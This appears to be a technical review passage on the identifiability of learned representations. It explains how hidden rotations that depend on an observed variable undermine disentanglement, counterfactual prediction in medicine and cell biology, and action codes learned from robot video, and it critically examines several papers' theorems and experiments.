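With ρ = 0.95, this is 0.20 when Δ is zero, 0.26 when Δ is 10 degrees, and 4 when Δ is 90 degrees. If the background brightness changes between views, the objective therefore penalises an encoder that rotates the code with the brightness. If both views have the same background, as two crops of one photograph usually do, Δ is always zero and the rotated code scores exactly as well as u.

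The theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes that everything in the encoder's input changes at the same rate. The encoder also tends to encode a background that stays constant within pairs, because any function of that background is identical in both views. *SplitJEPA* (2026) handles such data by reserving one block of the code for what the views share and another for what varies. Under its assumptions, the code is a single linear map that rotates each block separately, so the varying factors cannot be rotated by an angle that depends on the shared ones.

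In *DSReg*, Zheng and colleagues start from Klindt and colleagues' theorem and aim to remove the fixed rotation as well, so that the factors are known up to order and sign.

### How much data is enough?

All these theorems assume unlimited data. Lyu and Fu gave the first guarantee for finite samples in their 2022 paper, for the method that tells real pairs from shuffled ones. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, states a sharper result. To bring the mean correlation coefficient to 1 − ε with probability 1 − δ, the required number of samples is proportional to

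(n + log(1/δ))/(ε²Δ),

where n is the number of factors and Δ now measures how much the auxiliary variable changes them. It is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the factors' distributions under any two values of c. According to this formula, halving the error takes four times as much data, and doubling the number of factors roughly doubles it.

The formula is plausible, but the argument for it has serious gaps. The condition Δ > 0 does not guarantee that the factors can be recovered. For example, suppose two Gaussian factors have variance 1 and means (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) under three values of c. The smallest divergence is 2, yet a code rotated by 45 degrees fits the data perfectly and scores 0.71 however many samples there are. The proof assumes that the training loss curves upwards by at least Δ in every direction around the true solution, but rotating the code here leaves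 the loss unchanged, so the loss has no curvature in that direction.

The lower bound, which is supposed to show that no method can do better, is also doubtful. Jiang constructs many versions of the problem that differ in the signs of the factors' means and argues that a learner needs data to tell them apart. But all the versions share one mixing function f, so an encoder that applies the inverse of f scores a perfect 1 on every version without any data.

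The experiments do not support the predicted effect of sample size. In theory, the error should fall in proportion to n_s^(−0.5), where n_s is the number of samples. The best of 15 training configurations had an exponent of −0.0014, so the error hardly changed between 500 and 10,000 samples. Jiang attributes this to imperfect optimisation and reports that the error fell from 0.576 to 0.513 when training started near the true solution. With twenty times as much data, the theory predicts a fall to about 0.13.

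The reported sample sizes also conflict. In one experiment, 5,000 samples are enough for an error of 0.10 with ten factors and Δ = 1. In another with the same three values, the errors are between 0.53 and 0.65 and grow with longer training. The paper's rule of thumb, 500n/Δ samples for an error of 0.10, is therefore not a safe guide for planning an experiment. It would be more reliable to simulate data with a similar number of factors and segments and check how well the factors are recovered.

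## What goes wrong when the hidden rotation depends on an observed variable?

Collecting more data does not determine the rotation angle when every angle fits the data equally well. Whether this matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who only wants to generate new pictures with a given background brightness s is unaffected if the encoder rotates the code by θ(s), because the decoder rotates it back. Problems arise when someone infers a code at one value of s and uses it at another, where the rotation may differ.

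### Predicting what would have happened

A doctor may want to know whether a patient who recovered on a drug would have recovered without it. Nobody can observe the answer, because the patient either took the drug or did not. Let s be the treatment, u everything else about the patient that affects the outcome, and x = f(u, s) the outcome. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman describe the standard procedure for such counterfactual questions, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

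1. Infer u from the observed x and s.
2. Change s to the value in question.
3. Predict x from f, using the new s and the same u.

The procedure needs f, which is usually unknown, so researchers train a generative model to reproduce the distribution of x for each s and use that model as f. Its predictions can be wrong even under the ideal conditions that Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman assume, where the causal structure is known, u is independent of s, the data are unlimited and training is perfect.

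Suppose a person's two outcomes are x = u + (3s, 0), where u consists of two independent standard Gaussian factors and s is 1 for treated people and 0 for untreated people. Treatment raises the first outcome by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. A rival model is identical for s = 0 but has x = R(90°)u + (3, 0) for s = 1. Under both models, the outcomes are Gaussian with identity covariance, with mean (0, 0) for untreated people and (3, 0) for treated people, so the two models fit any data set equally well. If an untreated person has x = (1, 0), then u = (1, 0) under both models. The true model predicts that treatment would give (4, 0), while the rival rotates u to (0, 1) and predicts (3, 1).

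The general construction splits the values of s into two sets and rotates u in one of them, so predictions go wrong only when the observed s and the new s are in different sets. The true noise need not be Gaussian, because a generative model can first convert any continuous noise into an isotropic Gaussian. Only mechanisms whose output does not change when u rotates avoid the problem, and for them a single factor, the length of u, would be enough.

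A rotation by the same angle in every state does not change the counterfactual predictions. If the model's factor is g(u), with the same invertible g for every s, step 1 returns g(u) and step 3 undoes g before applying the true mechanism. For mechanisms that are invertible in u, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman also prove that the models that fit the data agree on every counterfactual only if their factors differ by such a fixed g. Counterfactual prediction therefore requires less than disentanglement, which even a fixed rotation destroys.

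Because rotating u does not change its distribution, the rival model also correctly predicts that treatment raises the first outcome by 3 on average. In the true model, the effect is exactly 3 for everyone, but in the rival it is 3 − u₁ − u₂, which is negative for 1.7% of people. Someone using the rival would therefore wrongly conclude that the treatment harms some patients.

### Why observing the state is not enough

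An observed auxiliary variable can make the factors identifiable if it changes their distribution in enough ways. The observed variable s fails this variability condition because u is independent of s and therefore has the same distribution for every s. Instead, s changes the mechanism, which allows the model to rotate u differently for each value of s.

A different observed variable c can help if it changes the distribution of u and affects x only through u and s. Suppose c is an age group, and the factors have variances (1, 1) in the young and (1, 4) in the old, regardless of treatment. The rival would then predict variances (4, 1) for treated old people, but the variances in the data are (1, 4). A half-turn, which replaces u by −u when s = 1, would still fit because it leaves every variance unchanged. To exclude it, c must also shift the means or change the shape of the distribution.

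An experiment with ellipses shows how much such a variable can matter. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) takes the experiment from an earlier study of invertible causal models. The two factors are the lengths of an ellipse's axes, s is an angle, and x is the point on the ellipse at that angle. Given one point, the model must predict x at every other angle. The earlier study's model, an invertible neural network, had an average error of 607% when u was independent of s and the model had no other information. With a suitable c, the error was 1%.

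### How large can the error be?

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman acknowledge that people often don't need exact identifiability, since they may tolerate small errors. This objection is sound, and in some simple cases the error can be bounded without further assumptions. For a random untreated person, any model that fits the data predicts an outcome under treatment with the same distribution as the true one, namely the distribution of x among treated people. Because the two distributions match, the mean squared distance between the predicted and true outcomes is at most four times the total variance of x among treated people.

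In the example the total variance is 2, so the average squared error is at most 8. The model that replaces u by −u reaches this limit. The rotation by 90 degrees has an average squared error of 4, which is no better than ignoring the person's own outcome and picking a treated person at random.

Whether an error of 8 is tolerable depends on the size of the effect. Treatment moves x by 3, a squared distance of 9, so the worst error is 89% of the squared effect. If treatment moved x by 30, the worst error would be less than 1% of the squared effect, and the ambiguity would hardly matter. The reply therefore works when s changes x much more than the hidden factors do, but it works poorly for photographs, where most variation comes from hidden factors.

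People often know something about f that rules out the worst alternatives, and Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a test to measure how much the remaining ones can differ. They train one model in the usual way, then train a second model of the same type to fit the data equally well while making its counterfactual predictions as different as possible from the first model's. Rewarding this difference without limit made training unstable, so they set a series of targets for it and recorded how well the second model fitted the data at each one.

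They tried the test on two simulated mechanisms:

* In the one-dimensional case, the brightness of a handwritten digit depended on its thickness and one Gaussian factor. The second model's fit began to worsen as soon as it had to disagree, as one would expect if the counterfactuals are identifiable.
* In the two-dimensional case, a randomly initialised neural network produced x from s and two uniform factors. The second model could disagree more and more without losing quality, until the normalised squared error reached about 1.

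An error of 1 equals the average squared change that s causes, so the learned model could be as wrong as one that predicted no change. The factors here were uniform, which confirms that non-Gaussian factors do not prevent such errors when the mechanism is an unrestricted network.

A large disagreement is strong evidence of ambiguity, because the test produces a rival that fits, but a small disagreement is weaker evidence against it, since the optimiser may have missed a rival. The one-dimensional test also left little room for a rival, because its model was given the correct form of the mechanism, in which thickness could only shift and rescale the factor before a fixed transformation. The test covers only mechanisms that the chosen type of model can represent, so its worst case may be too optimistic if the true mechanism is not among them.

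### Cells that can be measured only once

Measuring a cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell, so biologists cannot observe the same cell with and without a drug. Instead, they can train a conditional variational autoencoder on treated and untreated cells, encode an untreated cell, and decode its code as if the cell had been treated. CoMP, a method by Foster and colleagues, adds a penalty to such a model that makes the codes of treated and untreated cells overlap. If the codes follow an isotropic Gaussian, the penalty cannot prevent the decoder from rotating them for treated cells only, which makes the predictions wrong.

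Their learned codes were not Gaussian, however, and had no obvious symmetry. This suggested a repair. Suppose that x = D_s u, where D_s is an invertible matrix for each state and the factors in u are independent and non-Gaussian with variance 1. The argument has four steps:

1. Within each state, Comon's theorem determines D_s up to the order and signs of its columns.
2. If the model chose a different order or different signs in the two states, the distribution of its code would usually differ between them, which violates independence from s.
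3. The exception is a distribution that looks the same after the change of order or sign. Foster and colleagues assume that u has no such symmetry.
4. Any change is therefore common to both states and cancels in D₁D₀⁻¹, the matrix that turns an untreated outcome into a treated one.

The assumption in step 3 excludes many familiar distributions. Two Laplace factors with variance 1 can swap places and each can flip its sign, so eight models fit equally well but give different predictions. Even one symmetric factor leaves a sign undetermined.

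The researchers tested the predictions on immune cells from blood, some of which had been exposed to interferon-β, a protein that triggers an antiviral response. They predicted how the unexposed cells would have responded and compared the result with exposed cells of the same type. CoMP was more accurate than the other models, which tended to underestimate the expression of genes that interferon switches on. Its predictions were also stable across random training seeds.

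The theorem does not fully explain this success, because it assumes linear decoders, while the experiments used shallow nonlinear networks. With nonlinear decoders, a state-dependent swirl can preserve a non-Gaussian distribution too. Comparing cells by type would expose a model that turned monocytes into natural killer cells, but not one that reshuffled the cells within each type. Stability across seeds may only reflect a bias in training toward one solution.

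Cell-type labels provide a useful partial check, even if training does not use them. Foster and colleagues aligned tumour samples with cancer cells grown in the laboratory, and used a silhouette coefficient to measure how well the two groups mixed. The coefficient is near zero when they mix well. Celligner, an existing alignment method, scored 0.082 over all samples but 0.568 when they computed the score separately for each cancer type, so the two groups overlapped well overall but much less within each type. CoMP scored 0.023 over all samples and 0.094 by cancer type.

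### Repairs for nonlinear mechanisms

*Modeling Causal Mechanisms with Diffusion Models for Interventional and Counterfactual Queries* has a theorem for three or more factors whose assumptions exclude the rotation example. Let q_s(u) be the code that the encoder assigns to u in state s. The theorem assumes that the Jacobian of q_s is c(s)A, where c(s) is a number and A is the same orthogonal matrix for every state. A state-dependent rotation violates this assumption because its matrix changes with s.

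The assumption rules out almost every way the code could depend on s. A function whose Jacobian is the same at every u must have the form q_s(u) = c(s)Au + d(s), so the codes of u in two states can differ only by a rescaling and a shift. Independence from s is then needed only to fix the scale and the shift. The paper calls the assumption "highly restrictive and difficult to verify".

The paper also shows that, under the conditions of its theorems, the counterfactual error cannot exceed the worst reconstruction error. It suggests using reconstruction error, which anyone can measure on a model's own data, as an estimate of the counterfactual error. This estimate can be wrong when the conditions don't hold. In the worked example, the rival reconstructs every observation perfectly, but it predicts (3, 1) when the correct answer is (4, 0), an error of 1.41.

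Wu and colleagues bound the counterfactual error by two terms: the reconstruction error, and the squared distance between the codes of the observed outcome and the true counterfactual outcome, multiplied by a factor for how much the decoder stretches distances. Their diffusion model has no reconstruction error because its procedure is exactly invertible. For the rival, all the error comes from the second term, because the code of (1, 0) at s = 0 is (1, 0), but the code of (4, 0) at s = 1 is (0, −1).

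To make this second term vanish, they rely on the theorem that a code independent of s must be equivalent to u. They prove it in an appendix, with separate proofs for different numbers of factors. For one factor, they assume that the outcome increases with the factor. For three or more, they argue that independence forces q_s to preserve angles, apply Liouville's theorem to conclude that q_s is linear apart from a shift, and then argue that the matrix cannot depend on s because the code has the same distribution for every s. The first and last of these steps fail in general. Independence constrains only the determinant of the Jacobian, and a swirl has determinant 1 without preserving angles. And when u is an isotropic Gaussian, a rotation R(θ(s)) leaves the distribution of the code unchanged while the matrix varies with s.

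Only the proof for two factors addresses this rotation, by assuming that the distribution of u is not rotationally symmetric. This assumption is not always enough, because factors that are uniform on a square satisfy it, yet a quarter-turn leaves their distribution unchanged. If s varies continuously and the code varies continuously with it, the angle cannot jump from 0 to 90 degrees, so the assumption is enough for the square. But if s records whether a patient takes a drug, the angle can jump, and the model needs the stronger condition of Foster and colleagues, that no change of order or sign preserves the distribution.

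In practice, a well-trained diffusion model has no free angle. For each s, the distribution of x given s determines the path that the deterministic version of the model follows between data and noise. In the worked example this path is a plain shift, so the model predicts (4, 0). If the true process rotated u by 90 degrees at s = 1, the data would be the same, so the model would still predict (4, 0) and be wrong.

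### The cheapest map

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues turn a preference of this kind into an explicit assumption. In one dimension, it is enough to assume that x increases with u. They replace this condition with one from optimal transport, which studies the best way to move one distribution onto another. By Brenier's theorem, if the distributions are sufficiently regular, exactly one map between them minimizes the average squared distance that points move, and this map is the gradient of a convex function. They assume that for every s the true mechanism is this map from the distribution of u to the distribution of x given s. Fixing the distribution of u then fixes the whole model.

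In the worked example, the plain shift by (3, 0) has an average cost of 9. A shift combined with a rotation by θ costs 9 + 4(1 − cos θ), which is 13 at 90 degrees, so the assumption rejects the rival. The paper describes the cheapest map as monotone, meaning that for any u and u′ the difference f(u, s) − f(u′, s) has a non-negative inner product with u − u′. But this condition alone would not exclude the rival, because for a rotation the inner product is cos θ ‖u − u′‖², which is non-negative up to 90 degrees. What excludes the rotation is the requirement that the map be a gradient. The Jacobian of a gradient is symmetric, and that of a rotation is not, unless the angle is 0 or 180 degrees. (Convexity excludes 180 degrees.)

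Some real mechanisms are rotations. Let s be the angle of a camera and x the position of an object in the picture, measured from the centre. Turning the camera about its viewing axis rotates x. If objects are spread evenly in all directions, the distribution of x is the same at every camera angle, so the map that moves points the least leaves every point in place. The model would then predict that turning the camera has no effect on the picture.

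The assumed distribution of u also affects the answer. Suppose the observations form a Gaussian cloud with standard deviations 2 and 1, whose long axis is horizontal when s = 0 and at 45 degrees when s = 1. The table gives predictions at s = 1 for someone observed at (2, 0) when s = 0.

| Model, each fitting the data exactly | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Cheapest maps from an isotropic Gaussian | (1.5, 0.5) |
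| Cheapest maps from the cloud at s = 0 | (1.55, 0.66) |
| A mechanism that turns the cloud by 45° | (1.41, 1.41) |

The two optimal transport models differ because a counterfactual prediction applies one map backwards and then another forwards, and two optimal transport maps in a row need not make an optimal transport map. The paper's theorem fixes the distribution of u as uniform on a cube and states that the resulting map from observed to counterfactual outcomes is monotone, which would preserve a kind of ranking between individuals. A remark in an appendix gives a sufficient condition for this, on the Jacobian of the combined map. With Gaussian noise, the condition fails for two clouds that are nine times as long as they are wide and lie at 45 degrees to each other.

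On the ellipses, with u independent of s, the method's average error was 0.76%, compared with 607% for the earlier model. But a standard flow model, which transforms noise into data in many small steps without seeking the minimum-cost map, reached 2.3%. Like a diffusion model, it selects one particular map for each s. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from favoring a particular map, whether or not it is the minimum-cost one. Finding the minimum-cost map helped most when the flow used only two steps, reducing the error from 33.6% to 1.06%.

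The researchers also generated counterfactual chest X-rays, for example by changing the patient's recorded race. They scored the results on whether changing nothing returns the same image, whether the new image shows the attribute they set, and whether reversing a change restores the original. Their flows improved on earlier models in all three, though the researchers warn that this does not establish causal validity. The rival from the worked example passes all three checks even though it is wrong about the individual. It reconstructs (1, 0) exactly, its predictions for s = 1 have the distribution of real treated outcomes, and changing s back takes (3, 1) to (1, 0).

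The available repairs differ mainly in the kinds of process that they exclude.

| Assumption | Factors | A process that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| x increases with u in every state | One | A drug that helps the weak and harms the strong enough to reverse their order |
| Linear mechanism, non-Gaussian u without symmetries | Any number | Gene activity that levels off at high doses |
| Jacobian of the code is c(s)A | Three or more | An encoder that bends the code differently in each state |
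| Cheapest map from a known distribution of u | Two or more | A turning camera |
| Another observed variable changes the distribution of u | Any number | Age also alters how the drug works |

A user who knows how the data were generated can sometimes judge whether a violation is likely. The distribution of x given s cannot be used to detect a violation, because it is the same under the true model and the alternative models.

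### Actions inferred from video

The same ambiguity affects attempts to learn actions from video. A video of a robot shows what happened, but usually not the command that caused it. Engineers can train an encoder that compares two successive frames and returns a code for the action, and a decoder that predicts the next frame from the current frame and the code. If the code can hold only a little information, it should contain only what the current frame does not reveal about the next one. A few recordings with known commands then show which code stands for which command.

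Here s is the current frame (the state), u is the hidden command and x = f(u, s) is the next frame. The decoder receives s, so it can interpret the same code differently in different states. Suppose a robot on a rail can move left or right, and the code is 0 or 1. A model can predict the next frame perfectly whether 0 means "left" everywhere or means "left" on one half of the rail and "right" on the other. With four commands and ten separate situations, each situation has 24 possible labellings, so fixing the labels in one situation still leaves about 2.6 trillion combinations for the other nine.

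If the robot moved left 70% of the time in every state s, requiring the code to be independent of s would rule out the swap, because the swap would make 0 common on one half of the rail and rare on the other. But the commands in real videos depend on the situation. A robot near the left end mostly moves right, so forcing its code to have the same distribution everywhere would give the wrong labels.

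Continuity gives a better argument when there are finitely many commands. Assume that each command's effect changes continuously with the state s, that different commands always have different effects, and that every command occurs in every state. For a fixed code, the decoder's prediction is a continuous function of s, and in a perfect model it always equals the effect of one of the commands. If the code switched from "left" to "right" as the state varied, the prediction would have to cross the gap between the two effects and would be wrong on the way. So if the set of states is connected, meaning that one can move between any two states without leaving it, the code must stand for the same command everywhere. A few labelled examples from one place are then enough to label the whole recording.

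Each assumption can fail in ordinary footage:

* Recordings of two different rooms may form two separate sets of states, and the labels in one need not match those in the other.
* If the robot gets stuck on one section of the rail whatever the command, the effects of "left" and "right" coincide there, and the labels can swap between one side and the other.
* If a command occurs only in two distant places, its code may differ between them.

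The wider a gap in the recordings, the more easily a decoder can learn to swap the labels inside it. Suppose the two commands move the robot 1 cm to the left or right, so their outcomes are 2 cm apart. If no frame shows the robot on a certain 1 mm stretch, a decoder could swap the labels there, but its prediction would have to change about twenty times as steeply as the true mechanism does, which a smooth network is unlikely to learn. Across an unrecorded metre, the extra steepness is only about 2%, so smoothness does little to prevent a swap.

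### Why continuity does not stop a rotation

Many commands are continuous, such as the direction and speed of a robot's hand. Suppose the hand moves over a table by a small displacement u, with independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance. Let s be the hand's distance from the left edge, from 0 to 1 metre. An encoder can return z = R(90° × s)u, and the decoder can undo the rotation because it also receives s. Everything in this model is smooth, yet the code z = (1, 0) stands for different displacements at different positions. It stands for (1, 0), or right, at the left edge, for (0.5, −0.87) two-thirds of the way across, and for (0, −1), or towards the near edge, at the right edge.

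The proof for finitely many commands fails here because an angle, unlike a label, can change continuously. Requiring the states to be connected does not help, since the angle can still change along any path between them. If training limits the size of the code but not its distribution, u need not even be Gaussian, because the decoder can undo any invertible change that depends on s.

Restricting the code to a few values does not remove the problem when the true commands are continuous. Suppose all displacements have the same length, all directions are equally common and the code has eight values. The model does best by dividing the directions into eight sectors of 45 degrees and predicting the middle of each. Rotating the sectors does not change the prediction error, so they can turn gradually as the hand moves across the table. The continuity argument does not apply here because it requires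 a finite number of true commands with separate effects.

The hidden rotation causes errors when someone uses the codes to control a robot. Suppose all labelled examples come from the left edge, where the code equals the displacement. A controller that converts codes to movements the same way everywhere will move the hand in a direction that is off by θ(s). For a rotation by θ, the average squared error is 2(1 − cos θ) times the average squared displacement. That factor is 0.27 at 30 degrees, 1 at 60 degrees (the same as if the robot stood still), and 2 at 90 degrees.

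Using labels from all over the table reduces the error but can hide its cause. If the hand is equally likely to be at any distance from the left edge, the best single linear function of the code predicts the displacement with an R² of 0.81. The predicted direction is wrong by 45 degrees at both edges, but someone who saw only the R² could mistake this for a good representation with some noise. Plotting the error against s would reveal the pattern. Letting the linear function vary with s could correct the error, if the labelled positions are close enough together to follow the angle.

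Without labels, an engineer could require the decoder to give each code the same displacement everywhere, so that x = s + h(z), where s and x now stand for the hand's full position before and after the move and h does not depend on s. This constraint excludes the rotation because the decoder can no longer undo it, but it also assumes that displacement is the right description of the action. The motors of a jointed arm turn its joints, so the same elbow command moves the hand in a different direction when the shoulder has turned. The displacement and the joint command then differ by a transformation that depends on s, and the video alone does not determine which one the engineer wants.
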